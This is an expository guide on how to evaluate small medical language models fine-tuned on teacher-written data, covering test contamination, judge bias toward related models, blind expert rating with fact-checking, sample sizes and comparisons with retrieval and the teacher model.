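The smaller model can score higher after training without having learned anything useful about the field. It may only have learned to pick an option in multiple-choice questions, write longer answers or imitate the stronger model's style. The builder should therefore plan the test before training, so that a wish to defend the results doesn't influence its design.

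### The test step by step

1. Decide what the student must do better and how large a gain would justify using it, for example five points more accuracy.
2. Have experts who wrote no seeds and revised no pairs write new questions, and keep these away from everyone who works on the dataset.
3. Search the training data for pairs that overlap with the test questions, and remove them before training.
4. Run the starting model and the student on the same questions, each with the prompt that suits it best.
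5. Score questions with definite answers by program, and have experts compare the open answers without knowing which model wrote them.
6. Check the facts in the open answers separately, against sources.
7. Test abilities that the dataset does not cover.

It also helps to collect two sets of answers from the starting model and compare them as if they came from different models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check. The two sets should tie, so a clear "gain" means the scoring is faulty or its error margins are too narrow.

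### Medical models against their starting models

*Evaluating the effectiveness of biomedical fine-tuning for large language models* (Dorfner, Dada and colleagues, 2025) compared medical models with general ones on tests that the medical models had probably not trained on. These were case challenges from two medical journals and clinical tasks such as summarising documents and assigning diagnosis codes. The medical models generally did worse and made up more information. On one journal's cases, OpenBioLLM-70B scored 66.4% and the general Llama 3 model of the same size scored 65.0%. On the other journal's cases, OpenBioLLM-8B scored 30.0% and the general Llama 3 model of its size scored 64.3%.

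Medical training may not explain all of that 34-point gap, because Dorfner's team compared OpenBioLLM-8B with the version of Llama 3 that Meta had also trained to follow instructions. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) lists plain Llama 3 as OpenBioLLM-8B's starting model. Compared with plain Llama 3, and with no worked examples in the prompt, OpenBioLLM-8B was still significantly worse on 54% of medical knowledge tests and better on none.

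Jeong and colleagues compared each of ten medical models with its starting model. They chose the prompt separately for each model, from up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples, because a prompt tuned to the medical model puts the starting model at a disadvantage. With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models were significantly better in 12% of comparisons on medical knowledge and significantly worse in 38%, and the rest were ties.

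The medical models lost some comparisons because of the form of their answers. Without worked examples, they lost 35% of comparisons when they wrote freely, but only 15% when the program forced them to name an option. The team also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each test's training questions. The medical models then led by an average of 1.6 points on medical knowledge, but showed no significant overall advantage on questions about clinical notes.

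These results are only partly about instruction datasets, since at least four of the ten models learned from medical articles and guidelines instead of pairs. Two models trained on questions or conversations, Med42-v1-70B and Clinical-Camel-70B, beat their starting model, Llama 2, on most of the clinical-note tests when the prompt had no examples. But Llama 2 had no instruction training, so they may have improved mainly by learning to answer prompts.

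Fully Open Meditron improved most of its student models, but Gemma 3, the strongest starting model, gained only about a point. This may be because medical training mainly helps weaker models. AlpaCare, another often-cited success, was trained on 52,000 pairs that GPT-4 generated from 167 expert-curated seeds. Nazar and colleagues report that it beat the best existing medical models by up to 38.1% on open medical requests. That comparison can help a hospital choose between medical models, but it does not measure what the pairs added to AlpaCare's starting model.

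### Overlap that a word filter misses

Most overlap filters look for shared wording, so they can miss a test question that poses nearly the same problem as a training question in different words. For example, a test question might describe a 34-year-old woman with an uncomplicated urinary tract infection and an eGFR of 30, while a training question describes "a woman of 41 with simple cystitis and poor kidney function". The two share almost no phrases, but a student model that has memorised "fosfomycin" from the training question can answer the test question.

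Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their filter. Their teacher worked from the training portions of several exam collections and could have restated content that also appears in the test portions. They also drew seeds for the new case descriptions from MOOVE, the collection that supplied their test of open answers. When they left those descriptions out of the training data, the trained Apertus-70B won 75.5% of comparisons against its starting model, down from 79.6%. Some of its success may therefore have come from practice on similar cases.

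A program can rank training pairs by similarity in meaning to each test question, and an expert can then read the closest few. The builder should also write two sets of questions. One set covers guidelines that went into the dataset, to measure whether the smaller model learned them, and the other covers guidelines that the builder held back, to measure whether the model can do more than repeat what it learned.

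Test questions written by the teacher model are a poor substitute for either set, because they reflect its patterns and gaps. Apartsin and Aperstein note that almost all of their thirteen case studies test models on synthetic text, which leaves open how well the models would handle messages from real patients.

### What multiple-choice tests miss

In a multiple-choice question, the model has to recognise the right answer among the options, but a doctor's request has no options, may come with a long record, and may have no answer in that record. *Does Biomedical Training Lead to Better Medical Performance?* (Dada, Koraş and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve medical models with general ones on six clinical tasks. The table shows changes in points for four of them, with exam results taken from earlier reports.

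| Medical model | Multiple-choice exams | Tasks with short texts | Tasks with long records |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | +4.1 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Med42-8B | +0.5 | +2.5 | −1.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | +1.5 | −4.8 | −10.5 |
| Med42-70B | +2.8 | −7.6 | −15.1 |

All four models improved on exams, but only BioMistral-7B, which had the weakest starting model, improved on both kinds of clinical task. Med42's exam gains are even less informative because its training data included the exam collections.

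One task measured whether a model recognises that a patient's record does not contain the answer. Med42-70B scored 79 points lower on this task than its starting model, a dangerous loss that no exam score would show. Some of the medical models also made up diagnosis codes by counting upwards.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues report results for an older medical model, Llama-3.1-70B-Meditron, that support the same conclusion. It scored 0.3 to 3.1 points higher than the general Llama 3.1 on each of the four exam-style tests, but on the open conversations in HealthBench it scored 13.1, compared with 20.3 for the general model.

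### Judges that favour their relatives

Open-ended answers must be read to be graded, and a model judge is much cheaper than a doctor. But the judge may score a student higher because the student was trained on a related model's answers. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three models that served as both teachers and judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3. Each model answered the same 30,000 prompts, and the team trained copies of two student models on each set of answers. All three judges then compared the trained students in pairs.

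For teachers *A* and *B*, let *W*_AA be the win rate that judge *A* gives to *A*'s student, and let *M*_A be the average of the win rates that the two judges give to that student. The bias score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{AA}-M_A}{M_A}+\frac{W_{BB}-M_B}{M_B}\right)$$

If each judge gives its own student 62% and the other judge gives that student 38%, the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%. The pair GPT-4o and Gemini scored close to this, with 23.6% for Mistral students and 27.9% for Qwen students. Llama and Gemini scored 16.4% and 21.9%. GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no bias (−0.1% and 1.7%), so the effect is large for some pairs of judges but not all.

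The bias weakened as the judge and the teacher became less closely related:

| Judge's relation to the teacher | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Different model from the same series | 8.9% |
| Same developer, different series | 2.8% |

The judges were most biased towards the smallest student models, which matters for the models discussed here. They were also more biased on subjective questions than on mathematics. They could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so the preference seems to come from style and layout. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

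The bias score only measures disagreement between judges, but the team also used comparisons that people had already decided. GPT-4's rate of wrongly favouring student models related to it was 17.8 points higher than its rate of wrongly ruling against them. Changing the prompt did not help, but adjusting GPT-4's verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the difference to 7.3 points.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues found no such favouritism in their teacher, GPT-OSS-120B. Across eight judges, the trained Apertus-70B won between 73.2% and 93.7% of comparisons with its starting model, counting ties as half a win, and GPT-OSS-120B gave it 76.1%. But for EuroLLM-22B, the result depended on the judge. Two Qwen judges gave the trained version 54.0% and 67.2%, while GPT-OSS-120B gave it 43.7%, which would mean training made it worse. A builder should use judges from at least two families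 unrelated to the teacher, and check them against experts on part of the test.

Judges also tend to reward length. Automatic ratings of CoachLM's longer answers rose far more than human ratings did. AlpacaEval, a common test of open answers, adjusts for length in its second version. The builder can set the same word limit for both models and report separately how often the student wins with the shorter answer. Measuring similarity to reference answers does not solve the problem if the teacher wrote them. The study-abroad adviser, for example, became more similar to its teacher but less accurate.

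### Blind ratings and a separate check of facts

A fluent answer can win a comparison because of unchecked claims. In one example from Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, a doctor at the university hospital in Lausanne asks how blood markers could help predict a girl's recovery from a brain injury. The student trained on the Meditron data answered with a table of markers and stated which tests the hospital's laboratory offers, although the question did not mention the laboratory. The judge praised this answer for being tailored to the hospital and marked down the other for lacking such details. The judge had only the two answers, so it could not check whether the details were true.

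Experts make the same mistake if they have to rate quality and accuracy at once. It is better to have one expert choose the more useful answer, with the answers in random order and the same layout, and another check each medical claim against a source. The second expert only needs to mark each claim "correct", "wrong" or "cannot tell", and separately flag errors that could harm a patient. The builder should report the number of these serious errors in each model's answers alongside the win rate, because a smaller model that wins 60% of comparisons but gives twice as many wrong doses has not improved.

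### Lost general ability

A specialised model still has to follow instructions, hold a conversation and produce the format that other software expects. Training on the full Meditron dataset lowered Gemma-3-27B's score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, from 76.3% to 53.4%. The same dataset barely changed OLMo-2-32B's score, which went from 68.6% to 68.2%, so a result from one student model can't be assumed to hold for another.

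IFEval has only 541 prompts and a program can score it, so there is little reason to skip it. The builder should add some tasks from the intended workplace that need no specialist knowledge, such as shortening a letter or filling in a form. Long inputs are also worth testing, because Dada and colleagues found that medical models often repeated themselves and failed to follow instructions about long records.

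### How many questions a five-point gain requires

Small tests often can't distinguish a useful gain from luck. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models question by question, because many of the same questions will be easy or hard for both. This requires no extra testing and usually reduces the noise.

Let *b* be the share of questions that only the trained student gets right, *c* the share that only the starting model gets right, and *d* = *b* − *c* the gain in accuracy. The number of questions needed is roughly

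$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(b+c-d^2)}{d^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of size *d*. If only the student is right on 15% of questions and only the starting model is right on 10%, then *d* is 0.05 and *n* is 7.84 × 0.2475 / 0.0025, or about 780 questions.

| Comparison for a five-point gain | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Same questions, models differ on 15% | 460 |
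| Same questions, models differ on 25% | 780 |
| Same questions, models differ on 35% | 1,090 |
| Different questions for each model, 60% against 65% correct | 1,470 per model |

If the two models' results differ on 25% of 200 test questions, the test can reliably detect only a gain of about ten percentage points or more. Detecting a two-point gain would take about 4,900 questions. Published rankings often don't account for this. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for these calculations, re-analysed a public ranking of models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models were not statistically significant.

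Ten questions about one guideline provide less information than ten about different guidelines, because a model that misunderstands the guideline may fail all ten. In one reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the link between questions on the same passage tripled the margin of error. If the margin doubles, the builder needs four times as many questions to reach the same precision, so it is better to cover many guidelines with one or two questions each. Repeating a question also helps when a model's answers vary, but it cannot replace new questions.

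Few projects can have experts rate 780 pairs of open answers. A practical compromise is to use about 800 short questions with definite answers to measure accuracy, and about 200 open questions for blind rating. Two hundred comparisons with a clear winner are enough to detect a difference if the student wins 60% of them. Reading 200 pairs at three minutes each takes ten hours, not including fact-checking.

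None of these figures accounts for random variation between training runs. If the budget permits, the builder should train the smaller model two or three times with different random seeds and test every version.

### Isolating the experts' contribution

A gain over the starting model shows that the whole process worked, but not that the experts were worth their fees. To measure their contribution, the builder needs four versions of the dataset with the same prompts:

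- raw answers from the teacher
- the same answers after a model has revised them
- the same answers after an expert has revised them
- answers that experts wrote without a draft

The builder then trains a separate copy of the same starting model on each version, with the same number of pairs and training steps, and tests all four trained models. The difference in test results between the models trained on expert-revised and raw answers measures the full effect of expert revision. The difference between expert-revised and model-revised answers matters more for the budget, because it measures what the expert adds beyond a cheap second pass by a model. Comparing expert-written with expert-revised answers shows whether starting from a draft helps or harms.

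Experts and models should follow the same written standard, including a target length, or the test may only measure who wrote more. Experts should receive prompts at random so the best writers don't all end up in one group.

Expert-written answers cost more than the same number of reviewed drafts. At the eye surgeons' speeds, ten hours would produce about 690 answers written from scratch or 1,290 reviewed drafts. Comparing the student trained on the expert-written set with a fifth student, trained on as many reviewed drafts as the same money would buy, would show which is the better use of the money.

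None of these projects compared all four versions. Liu and colleagues came closest with CoachLM, training student models on raw, expert-revised and model-revised versions of Alpaca, but their revisers were language experts who changed few of the pairs, and nobody wrote answers from scratch. The SCAR experiment included no expert-revised drafts, the eye surgeons' answers were not used to train a student model, and the hospital-summary experiment used GPT-5.5 in place of clinicians.

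### Alternatives to test alongside the student

Fine-tuning may work less well than a simpler approach, the most obvious being to give the starting model retrieval from the builder's documents. Dorfner and colleagues suggest that this may suit clinical work better than fine-tuning. A project that grounded its pairs can easily test this approach because it already has the documents.

The builder should test the starting model and the trained student on the same questions, with and without retrieval. If the starting model does as well as the student when both use retrieval, the training pairs have added little. When an answer is wrong, the builder should check whether the search found the right passage, since a better search engine may fix more errors than another thousand pairs.

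Better instructions are also worth testing as an alternative to fine-tuning. Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, compared the two approaches on 16 questions about HIV drug resistance studies. They fine-tuned models on answers and explanations for 250 papers, and for the instructions they wrote a set of if-then rules for each question.

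The test should also include a newer general model. In the comparison by Dada and colleagues, the next general version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model outscored BioMistral-7B on all six clinical tasks. If a dataset takes a year to build, the model trained on it should be compared with the small models released during that year.

The other essential comparison is with the teacher, GPT-OSS-120B, because a hospital with enough hardware could run it on site and skip the training. The teacher scored 88.3% on the MedQA exam questions, while the best student trained on the Meditron data scored 77.6%. On HealthBench, with the same judge, they were much closer, at 48.6 for the teacher and 47.2 for the student.

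In a study by Apartsin and Aperstein, the small model was no more accurate than the stronger one. GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 messages as if from women recovering from a caesarean section, and the team trained small models to sort them by urgency. The best small model got 97.5% right, and GPT-4o-mini got 98.0% without any training on the task. The test favours GPT-4o-mini because it wrote the messages to match the labels, so the small model might do better than GPT-4o-mini on real messages. The small model may still be the right choice if the messages cannot leave the hospital, but the builder should then justify it by privacy or cost.
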